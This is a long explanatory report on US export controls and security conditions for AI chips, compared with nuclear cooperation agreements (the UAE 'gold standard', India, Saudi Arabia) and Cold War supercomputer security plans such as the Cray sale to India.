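# Export controls and security conditions on AI chips as instruments of international norm setting

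## How chip licences carry conditions abroad

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods or know-how go abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, meaning processors powerful enough to fall under its advanced computing rules. Companies train and run AI models on these chips, often using many thousands at once, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. When a sale needs permission, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can approve it, refuse it, or approve it with conditions on who uses the chips, where they are kept and how the owner secures them.

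Governments now negotiate directly over chip supply. Qatar, for example, has a chip agreement with Washington. A condition in one licence affects one sale, but if one country after another gets the same condition, it starts to work like an international rule, even without a treaty. How far this can go depends partly on the legal mechanisms behind the licences.

### What a licence fixes

Every item on the American export control list has a code. AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter finds the item's code, then checks whether the destination, customer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence.

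Even before any conditions are added, a licence permits a specified quantity of chips to go to a specified recipient for a stated use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a seller of AI chips must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract to its application, and the Bureau will generally license no more than the quantity on it. The seller must also state the shipment's total computing power. If it knows the goods will go on to another country that also requires a licence, it must name that country.

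Licences can also carry conditions. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires among other things that the final recipient run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The applicant must demonstrate this to BIS, so a seller has to answer for how a foreign company runs its data centre. BIS has less control over the buyer. Delivered chips keep working even if the buyer breaks its commitments, and the most direct sanction is to refuse the next shipment. That sanction is effective only while the buyer wants more chips and cannot get equally good ones elsewhere.

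### How US law still applies after the chip has left

BIS claims authority over American goods wherever they are. Moving them from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing them to a new user or putting them to a new use inside the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can need its own licence. Suppose a German firm buys a server full of AI chips without needing a licence, and later wants to resell it to a firm in Kazakhstan. The resale needs American permission, even though both firms are foreign and the server has been in Germany for a year. Under the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access (the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country), chips already installed abroad can also come to need a new authorisation if their owner starts selling computing power to different customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access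 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

These controls would miss many AI chips if they covered only goods made in America. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule deals with this case. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two tests.

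The product test concerns how a chip is made. A foreign-made AI chip meets the test if it is the direct product of certain listed technology or software under US jurisdiction. It also meets the test if the plant that makes it, or any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine made directly from such US technology is therefore enough, and advanced chip plants contain many such machines.

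The destination test depends on where the chip is going. In the November 2024 text, it covered a list of countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain of those countries. The scope is now worldwide, and the November 2026 rule keeps it that way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that meets both tests falls under US rules, but whether its sale needs a licence is decided separately.

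A recent penalty shows the reach of this kind of rule, though it was imposed under a different branch of the rule and involved much less advanced goods. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei and its affiliates, which were on a US list of restricted parties. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million, half the value of the goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates*. Because Bosch reported itself, the case is good evidence that a large European company takes the rule seriously, but much weaker evidence that BIS can detect violations abroad that nobody reports.

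### What country groups do

BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A:5 contains the most favoured partners. The D groups list countries that raise concerns. D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

In its October 2023 rule on advanced computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) required a licence for AI chips sent to any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless the country was also in A:5 or the second-best group, A:6. The rule set a presumption of denial for licence applications covering D:5 and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the remaining destinations. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists the countries affected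 at the time, which included Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam, Mongolia and Georgia. By the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the November 2026 rule raised the number of countries from about 40 to about 45.

The licence requirement applies to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the firm operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence, just as its parent in Shenzhen does. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, after the collapse of a broader rule had left some doubt (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

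A government can do little to change the technical definition of an AI chip, but it can bargain over its country group. BIS can offer a better group as a reward and grant only some of its benefits at a time. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates from group D:4 to A:5. According to Legal 500, most chip transfers to the country still need a licence, with approval presumed, and only approved recipients are exempt.

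### Turning thresholds into chips

American rules express the power of a chip as its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. In practice, then, TPP is the operations figure from the manufacturer's datasheet times the length in bits of the numbers multiplied.

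Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Bit length is included because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold for control. If a chip has several modes, the highest TPP counts.

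Datasheets need some care. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 in its more powerful version, called SXM. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and a footnote in an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts performance without it at half. BIS counts only the figure without sparsity. So:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

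or roughly 15,800, a little over three times the threshold. The 16-bit figure gives the same result. The weaker plug-in card version of the H100 comes to about 12,100.

Most thresholds in the chip rules can be converted into H100s using this number. A million TPP is about 63 H100s. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of about 750.

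A chip also falls under the strictest controls if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of advanced circuitry. For a chip right at 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without this density test, a buyer could order more, smaller chips instead. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and none measures memory or the links between chips, so "758 H100s" describes arithmetic capacity and only loosely indicates what a customer could train.

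The rules have changed nearly every year. The October 2022 controls targeted China. A year later BIS dropped a test of how fast chips exchange data, added the density test and extended the licence duty to the D groups. It tightened the rules again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added the controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster see a long trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Miller & Chevalier's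 *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) points instead to a growing use of export controls for foreign policy in general, rather than mainly for national security.

### Conditions on sites, users and governments

The conditions that matter for other countries fall into three kinds, which differ mostly in who is able to keep the promise.

Site conditions cover the building and the machines in it, and include guards, network protection, a count of the chips and a right of entry for inspectors. Such conditions predate AI chips. Applicants to export high-performance computers to certain countries must include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user, and BIS publishes a sample plan. A site's owner can meet these conditions alone, and a visitor can check many of them in a day.

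Conditions on users are meant to address remote access, which lets a firm compute on chips it could never import. The standard remedy is customer screening, in which the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. Screening is harder to verify than a fence, because customers change and an owner can hide behind several layers of companies. BIS has responded by shifting the burden to exporters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS will presume an exporter knew of a restricted use if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its screening.

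Some conditions go beyond the sale and cover the buyer's government or other suppliers. A government might promise to prevent diversion, the movement of chips to a user or place the licence does not allow, or to keep a rival power's equipment out of its networks. No data centre company can deliver these things, so the state must give a government assurance, a written promise separate from the buyer's. When BIS upgraded the Emirates, it cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion and also noted a renewed promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. The investment promise is unrelated to guarding chips, and such terms make it harder to tell which part of a bargain another country is being asked to copy.

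Some licence terms fit none of the three. The January 2026 rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume sold for use in the United States. The cap restricts the seller to benefit American customers, and no third country has a reason to adopt it as a security practice.

### From one agreement to a norm

Talk of "setting standards" through chip sales tends to run together three stages that call for different evidence.

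A template is a set of terms first agreed with one state and later offered to others in substantially the same form. The sign of a template is that two agreements impose the same duties in nearly the same words. This similarity shows that the supplier reuses its drafts, but it is weak evidence of what the recipients think of the terms.

A shared standard exists once several governments have adopted a single document that sets duties specific enough for one of them to violate. Uniform treatment by the United States is not enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the whole world, but it was an American regulation that no other government took part in adopting.

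A norm is a rule that states follow because they regard it as proper conduct, even when no supplier presses them to. Evidence of one would be a government requiring customer screening in data centres that contain no American chips, or keeping the requirement after the United States has dropped it. This is by far the hardest of the three to observe, because as long as Washington controls the supply of chips, a state that believes in the rule will act the same way as one that only wants its next shipment.

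Five questions make it possible to compare cases as far apart as reactor fuel and AI chips:

1. What could the supplier withhold, and could the buyer have got it from somebody else?
2. What exactly did the supplier demand, and from whom?
3. Who checked: the supplier, an international body, the buyer's own government, or nobody?
4. Did the next country get the same terms?
5. Did the terms last?

Supplier governments also change their minds. In 2023 BIS widened a programme that let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment into their plants in China without individual licences. In August 2025 it ended the privilege and gave the companies 120 days to apply for licences. A government that takes on permanent duties in return for easier access to chips runs the same risk of losing that access.

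## Nuclear cooperation agreements and the 2009 UAE terms

American law requires a commitment from the buyer's government before major nuclear exports, whereas a chip licence may or may not come with one. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars companies from exporting a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel until the United States has a cooperation agreement with the recipient government. The agreement does not oblige anyone to sell anything, and each shipment still needs its own export licence. Some writers on AI chips want to copy this system, partly because the recipient government takes on its duties before the first delivery.

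Enrichment and reprocessing cause most of the worry about nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent, but the same machines can make both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb. A country that buys its fuel abroad can run reactors without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel.

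### The nine criteria

An agreement with a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers must contain nine guarantees. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* both set them out. In plain words:

1. Everything the United States supplies stays under international inspection ("safeguards") permanently.
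2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspects the rest of the country's nuclear material, wherever it came from.
3. Nothing supplied goes into a nuclear explosive or serves any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its goods back, along with nuclear material made with them, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or breaks off IAEA safeguards.
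5. The recipient passes no material or secret data to anyone else without American consent.
6. It guards the material adequately.
7. It gets American approval before enriching or reprocessing supplied material, or material that supplied equipment has produced.
8. It gets approval before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the same sources.
9. If it receives sensitive technology, all these conditions also cover whatever it builds or makes with that technology.

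The Act itself makes only the first duty perpetual, so inspection of the supplied goods continues even after the agreement ends. American agreements usually include a clause that keeps the other duties in force while any of the material remains in the country. A state therefore can't easily wait out its obligations, though it might be able to wait out a licence condition that lasts only until the next purchase.

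The nine criteria in section 123 still leave a large gap. A recipient could mine its own uranium, buy enrichment machines from another supplier and enrich the uranium without US consent, as long as IAEA inspectors monitored the plant.

The president can exempt an agreement from a criterion, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An ordinary agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. If a partner breaks its promises, the Act requires exports to stop, though the president can waive this too. The right to demand goods back is probably less useful than it sounds, because a reactor that has run for ten years would be hard to ship home. Cutting off fuel and spare parts is a more realistic threat.

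### How American terms became supplier rules

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water supplied by the United States, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which is why the third guarantee rules out explosives of any kind.

Buyers who disliked American terms could also turn to other suppliers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors. That year seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published its first guidelines, under which members were expected to require inspection of exported items, physical protection and consent to re-export, and to show restraint in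 selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

In the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, Congress made "full-scope" safeguards, the inspection of all nuclear material in the buyer's country, a condition of American supply. The other suppliers did not jointly adopt that condition until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that earlier inspections had missed. The rule spread mainly from supplier to supplier, and once the main exporters shared it, a buyer had much less to gain by shopping around.

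Strong partners could resist American terms. Euratom, the European nuclear community, opposed an American veto over reprocessing, and US presidents extended cooperation one year at a time until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

The Suppliers Group now has 48 members. In 2011 the group agreed to export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA look for nuclear activities a government has not declared. Until it has one, an importing state may use other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board, including a regional arrangement. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, as noted by the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the Saudi deal.

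### What the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates signed its agreement in May 2009, and it took effect that December. Two terms went beyond the nine criteria. The first closed the gap over domestically produced fuel. The country "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" and may not enrich or reprocess there, whoever supplied the equipment. If it does either, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of the goods it supplied. The second term required the Emirates to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports.

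The Protocol matters because ordinary safeguards depend heavily on what a government declares. Under those safeguards, IAEA inspectors visit declared facilities and check the material there. The Protocol also lets them visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, ask about research and imports, and seek access to undeclared sites. The Emirates' Protocol entered into force in December 2010. Because the inspectors came from an international agency, the Emirates could accept them more easily than they might have accepted American ones.

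It is less clear how hard Washington had to push for the ban on enrichment. In a 2008 policy paper, the Emirati government had offered to give up enrichment, and it wrote the ban into its own law in 2009. It also bought its four reactors from South Korea, but their design contained American technology, so the United States still had a say in the sale, much as it now has a say in sales of chips made in Taiwan.

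In return for going first, the Emirates gained the right to ask for details, and for consultations on amending its own agreement, if another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East obtains more favourable terms in an American cooperation agreement. Amendment is not automatic, but the clause means that every later negotiation in the region also bears on the Emirati terms.

The UAE has so far kept its pledge not to enrich uranium. When the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep enriching, the newspaper Dawn published doubts about whether the UAE would stand by that pledge. The clause did not apply, because the Iran deal was not an American cooperation agreement. The UAE's agreement expires on 17 December 2039 and has no renewal terms, although people often describe the pledge as permanent.

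### Who else got the same terms

President Obama told Congress in 2009 that the agreement could "serve as a model for other countries in the region". The following year a State Department spokesperson called it "the gold standard", and the term came into common use. By 2011 the administration was telling Congress that it preferred to decide case by case whether to require a country to give up enrichment, and in December 2013, after a review, it confirmed that it would not require this of every country.

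That same month Taiwan signed an agreement that did include the renunciation. Taiwan is a special case because it relies on the United States for its defence and had earlier dropped a secret weapons effort under American pressure. It is the only partner besides the UAE to have accepted these terms. Two of the 26 agreements now in force meet the gold standard, according to Menton's (2026) Carnegie Endowment analysis, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*.

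Vietnam got softer terms in 2014. The preamble to its agreement includes a nonbinding political commitment to rely on the international market for fuel, and Congress did not block it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts this with the Middle East, where American negotiators insisted on a legally binding renunciation and talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled. Buyers could easily see that the terms varied by region.

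South Korea's 2015 agreement allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission agrees. Washington opposed using that option until November 2025, when President Trump reversed that position. The two governments are now negotiating over a Korean programme without American technology. Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have all signed agreements since 2018, but none of these agreements includes the full Emirati terms.

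The Additional Protocol has been adopted much more widely. Kerr and Nikitin list 25 partners with active agreements, counting Taiwan and Euratom, and all but Argentina and Brazil have a Protocol in force. Worldwide, 146 Protocols are in force, close to a hundred of them in states with no section 123 agreement, so American pressure on its own customers can't explain those. Many of these states have little or no nuclear industry, which makes inspection a light burden, but the Protocol still comes closer to being a norm than anything else in the Emirati deal. It was already an IAEA document open to every country twelve years before the Emirates signed.

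### The exception for India

India, whose nuclear test had prompted the supplier rules, was exempted from the central one in 2008. It has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and does not let the IAEA inspect all its facilities. The Bush administration wanted a partnership with it anyway. Congress passed a law in 2006 exempting cooperation with India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements. The Suppliers Group agreed to its own exception in September 2008, and a 40-year US-India agreement took effect that December.

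In return, India placed civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards and later signed an Additional Protocol, which critics consider weak. It obtained consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in a new plant under inspection.

Supporters of the US-India agreement had promised reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since. Giving up stricter rules in exchange for business has gone badly, though the agreement may have been worthwhile for other reasons. It also showed other buyers that a large enough strategic partner could negotiate an exemption from full-scope safeguards, the most widely shared condition in the system.

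### Saudi Arabia

Talks with Saudi Arabia began in 2012 and stalled for years because Riyadh would accept neither the renunciation nor the Additional Protocol. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman complicated the talks in 2018 by saying the kingdom would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

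Under the text, the two countries must complete a two-year joint study before supplied uranium, or uranium produced with supplied equipment, can be enriched. Both governments must then agree to the enrichment in writing. Enrichment is initially limited to 5 percent, and raising the limit to as much as 20 percent would require a second study. American companies may not share secret design data. In place of the Protocol, a bilateral safeguards agreement gives the IAEA short-notice access, normally within 24 hours, to "covered sites" where the two countries cooperate.

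Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, argues that the deal retains real limits: the 5 percent enrichment cap keeps any plant reasonably far from producing weapons material, the ban on secret data is a firm legal barrier, and the American exclusivity provisions in effect give Washington a veto over Saudi projects. Nephew, a former US official who worked on the Iran negotiations, had expected worse from press reports and still worries about cheating and precedent.

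The Arms Control Association's main objection concerns activity outside the covered sites. Saudi Arabia could apparently mine and mill uranium on its own without the extra inspections, and the IAEA would have no clear right to visit a suspicious site elsewhere. This seems to me the more important point, because the Protocol exists to find what a government hasn't declared. Nephew's veto also depends on Saudi Arabia continuing to work only with the United States. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study comes out against enrichment, Riyadh may pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner. Two side letters that could settle the matter are classified.

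A day after the signing was complete, the president added a condition, writing that approval was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement doesn't mention the accords. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that Saudi officials have avoided challenging the demand while they wait for Congress to finish its review.

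The Saudi deal is due to take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses vote to stop it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). The Senate is likely to vote in the week of 7 December, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that no House vote is expected before the deadline. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the resolution's sponsors have promised to keep trying to block the deal or add restrictions.

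The UAE can now request consultations under a clause in its 2009 agreement, and DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) describes it as unhappy with the Saudi terms. The clause helped persuade the UAE to accept the strictest agreement, but consultations could now lead to those terms being loosened. Menton doubts that the Saudi terms will become a template, because Washington may not accept a bilateral safeguards agreement from a country that also works with other nuclear suppliers.

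### Strict terms and rival sellers

Saudi Arabia had invited bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and its officials have long said they could turn to China or Russia instead. American companies and the Energy Department have preferred case-by-case terms, on the argument that if a buyer walks away, the United States loses the sale and has no say over what happens next. Menton accepts part of this argument, agreeing that rival suppliers would be keen to step in and have not usually asked for the same assurances.

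A related argument is that weaker terms are better than none. Even a weakened American agreement includes the nine criteria, among them permanent inspection of supplied goods and a US veto over enriching supplied uranium, neither of which Washington would have under a Russian contract.

But the argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to its customers, and neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. Russia's state company Rosatom makes money by selling fuel throughout a reactor's life, and a customer's own enrichment plant would threaten those sales. Washington may therefore have given up a condition to match an offer that no competitor was making. Jordan also fits the argument poorly. After its talks with the United States stalled, it chose Rosatom in 2013 but abandoned the project five years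 later, so strict American terms did not lead to a Russian reactor there.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether selling civil nuclear technology encourages weapons programmes. He coded more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and ran regressions that controlled for influences such as industrial capacity and security threats. States that received more civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced frequent military disputes. About 80 percent of the states that began weapons programmes had received civil help first. The four exceptions, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, started before such help was available.

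Many countries received civil help and never sought a bomb, which makes the 80 percent figure less striking. The regressions are better evidence, but a government that already wants weapons also has a reason to sign civil agreements, and it is hard to rule out that explanation with historical data. Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others challenged the study in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Miller argues that this is because a power programme attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

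The two findings may be partly compatible, since Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including those for research and training, while Miller studied power programmes. India's plutonium, for example, came from a research reactor. If Fuhrmann is right, a sale on weak terms can be worse than no sale, at least where the buyer has a dangerous neighbour. If Miller is right, power reactors give the supplier leverage as long as the buyer needs foreign fuel. An enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would weaken that leverage by reducing the country's need for foreign fuel.

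## Security plans for American supercomputers and satellites abroad

Buyers of supercomputers in the 1980s depended on the manufacturer for maintenance, much as reactor buyers depend on the seller for fuel. Few engineers outside the manufacturer could keep a supercomputer running, and almost all the manufacturers were American or Japanese. The US government used that dependence to impose its own security rules on foreign computer centres. It did much the same at foreign launch sites, where American satellites and rockets spend weeks. In both cases the terms governed who could touch or use a machine, so they resemble the chip agreements more closely than the nuclear terms do.

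### CoCom and the countries outside it

During the Cold War, Western suppliers coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949. By 1990 its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods, and the whole group reviewed each proposed sale of the most sensitive industrial goods to the Soviet bloc or China. A single objection could stop the sale.

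Traders in countries outside CoCom, such as Switzerland and Singapore, could buy a listed machine and resell it, and newly industrialising countries were starting to make such goods themselves. CoCom therefore asked non-members to provide import certificates and proof of delivery, control the resale of members' goods, control their own exports of listed goods, help with checks before licensing and after shipment, and cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

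The United States rewarded compliant countries with easier licensing. Sweden, Switzerland, Finland, Singapore and Austria received benefits between 1986 and 1989. One benefit let American firms supply a country's government agencies without individual licences. Another guaranteed a decision on each application within 15 days, or 30 if officials asked for more time. American officials granted benefits in steps as each country put the five elements into practice, and BIS later took the same piecemeal approach with the Emirates. By mid-1989 Switzerland and Finland had nearly all of the nine benefits, while Singapore had only two.

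This comes close to a template, since several countries worked through the same list of demands. But the rewards came from the United States. The National Academies found no CoCom-wide economic benefit for countries that cooperated and no real penalty for those that did not. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted this trade with neutral countries, so they had few restrictions to relax. Some were also uneasy about asking a third country to enforce foreign rules on its own territory.

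### The arrangement with Japan

CoCom covered exports to communist countries, so it did not apply to supercomputers sold to India or Brazil, or to Soviet scientists using machines in Western Europe. In March 1984 a committee of US agencies decided to seek an agreement with Japan, then the only other country making supercomputers, and the two governments reached one that year. If the agreement held, buyers who disliked American terms would face the same terms in Japan.

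According to the State Department's declassified papers *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), the central term was that both countries would add a clause to foreign sales barring access by nationals of countries under CoCom embargo. West Germany also took part. The governments kept the regime's existence secret, so outsiders could hardly have adopted it as a model of good conduct.

The papers also show that the United States had no such rule at home. Of 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, 65 were in the United States, and scientists from embargoed countries had used US machines for hundreds of hours. Japan had already rejected about three dozen visa applications to keep such scientists away from its own supercomputers. American negotiators had told the Japanese that the United States planned to act.

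In August 1985 most agencies backed a ban covering government-owned machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office said nobody had yet shown them the threat. Officials put off a decision on university computers until they had consulted academics, and the National Science Foundation objected that there were too many remote terminals to guard. The State Department paper warned that it would be hard to keep Japan and Germany in the arrangement without at least the government ban.

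Opinions differed on how strictly Japan enforced the guidelines. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports complaints from American manufacturers that Tokyo enforced them loosely and let Japanese firms sell where American firms could not. The Wisconsin Project, in *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, calls Japan's controls as strict as America's. Neither the manufacturers nor the Wisconsin Project was neutral, since the manufacturers had sales to win and the Wisconsin Project was arguing for tight controls.

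The two governments revised the arrangement several times. After the 1991 round, they agreed to consult each other before every supercomputer sale to a country of security concern, according to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991). They also hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were beginning to make supercomputers.

### What a site security plan contained

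For riskier destinations, the buyer had to sign a security plan for the site. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, listed 36 possible conditions in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), and officials chose from them case by case.

Some conditions in the security plans restricted who could use a supercomputer. Nationals of seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could have no password or physical access without American permission, and nobody could run work on their behalf. Other conditions covered what the machine ran. Guards would read the usage logs every day, keep them for at least a year, and stop a running program if they had doubts about it. Before a program could run at full scale, both the guards and the exporter's staff had to certify that it matched the approved purpose. The machine would then record how each job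 behaved, so that an unusual job might stand out from an approved one, such as a weather model.

The exporter's employees could be stationed at the site for a set period, and they had to be present when the centre opened accounts or assigned passwords. Only they could see the operating system's source code. They did all the maintenance and controlled the spare parts, and the site could keep only a minimum stock.

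An independent consultant, acceptable to both governments and paid by the buyer, would audit the site every quarter. American officials or the exporter could inspect at short notice at least once a year. The buyer's government had to promise to report signs of trouble and certify that the user had promised to follow the plan. This was a modest government assurance, since the government mainly passed on the user's promise.

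Banks, insurers and airline reservation systems usually had to meet fewer security conditions. A university also had to have a committee of its own experts review every request for computer time.

The Bureau of Export Administration could punish a violation by cutting off spare parts. This made the plan much easier to enforce than a condition on an AI chip, which keeps working after delivery. A mid-1980s supercomputer would not have stayed useful for long without its maker's engineers. Johnston says controls worked until the middle or late 1980s because the machines were large and few in number and needed prolonged support.

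### The Cray sale to India

India was the hardest case. It wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. They would produce a 10-day forecast in about five hours, compared with more than 150 on slower machines. But India had conducted a nuclear test in 1974 and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986, said the deal would be the first purchase of such a machine by a non-Western country.

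Talks had been stuck for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to make surprise inspections. India said both would infringe its sovereignty. It also showed interest in a Japanese machine, which should have been a weak threat given the arrangement with Tokyo. Washington and Tokyo had agreed that November on ground rules for competing over the sale, but within weeks Washington complained that Japan had broken them. In December the negotiators reached a tentative deal but kept its details secret. The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped both demands.

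The two governments signed two agreements in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, one covered this sale and the other set guidelines for later American computer exports to India. The guidelines gave at least one country standing terms for such purchases.

It is not entirely clear which model of the Cray X-MP India received. India had asked for a two-processor model, and Washington offered a smaller one. In a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, the US embassy praised a "powerful supercomputer relevant to its needs" but refused to say whether it was weaker than the one India had requested. According to Business Standard, however, the weather centre in New Delhi was using an X-MP/216, a two-processor model, in the late 1990s. Either the offer or the machine must have been upgraded at some point.

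The Americans supervised the computer closely, whatever they had conceded on paper. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct US security until 1994. Cray maintained it under the intergovernmental deal, and the weather centre paid. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts that when critics later asked whether India might use the machine for weapons work, Cray pointed to Indian press complaints that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off it. The complaints are decent evidence that the access list worked, because they came from people who resented it, but they don't rule out that an approved user ran something unapproved.

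India also wanted a stronger model, the Cray Y-MP, and the United States refused. Years of negotiation over the first Cray probably did as much as this refusal to start the programme that built PARAM, India's own supercomputer, though the refusal then added a grievance and created a market for an Indian machine. Many accounts treat the refusal as PARAM's origin, but the dates don't quite fit. The government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which built PARAM, in 1988. Martin and Raghuram place the refusal around 1989, while India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* puts it roughly a year earlier.

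C-DAC finished the first PARAM within three years, for 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). A single advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. The designers linked many ordinary processors together instead of building a single very fast one. They bought the processors from a British company, so India's replacement for the American machine still depended on foreign chips. By the late 1990s C-DAC was bidding against Cray to replace the weather centre's X-MP, though the best American computers were still about ten times faster than C-DAC's newest model.

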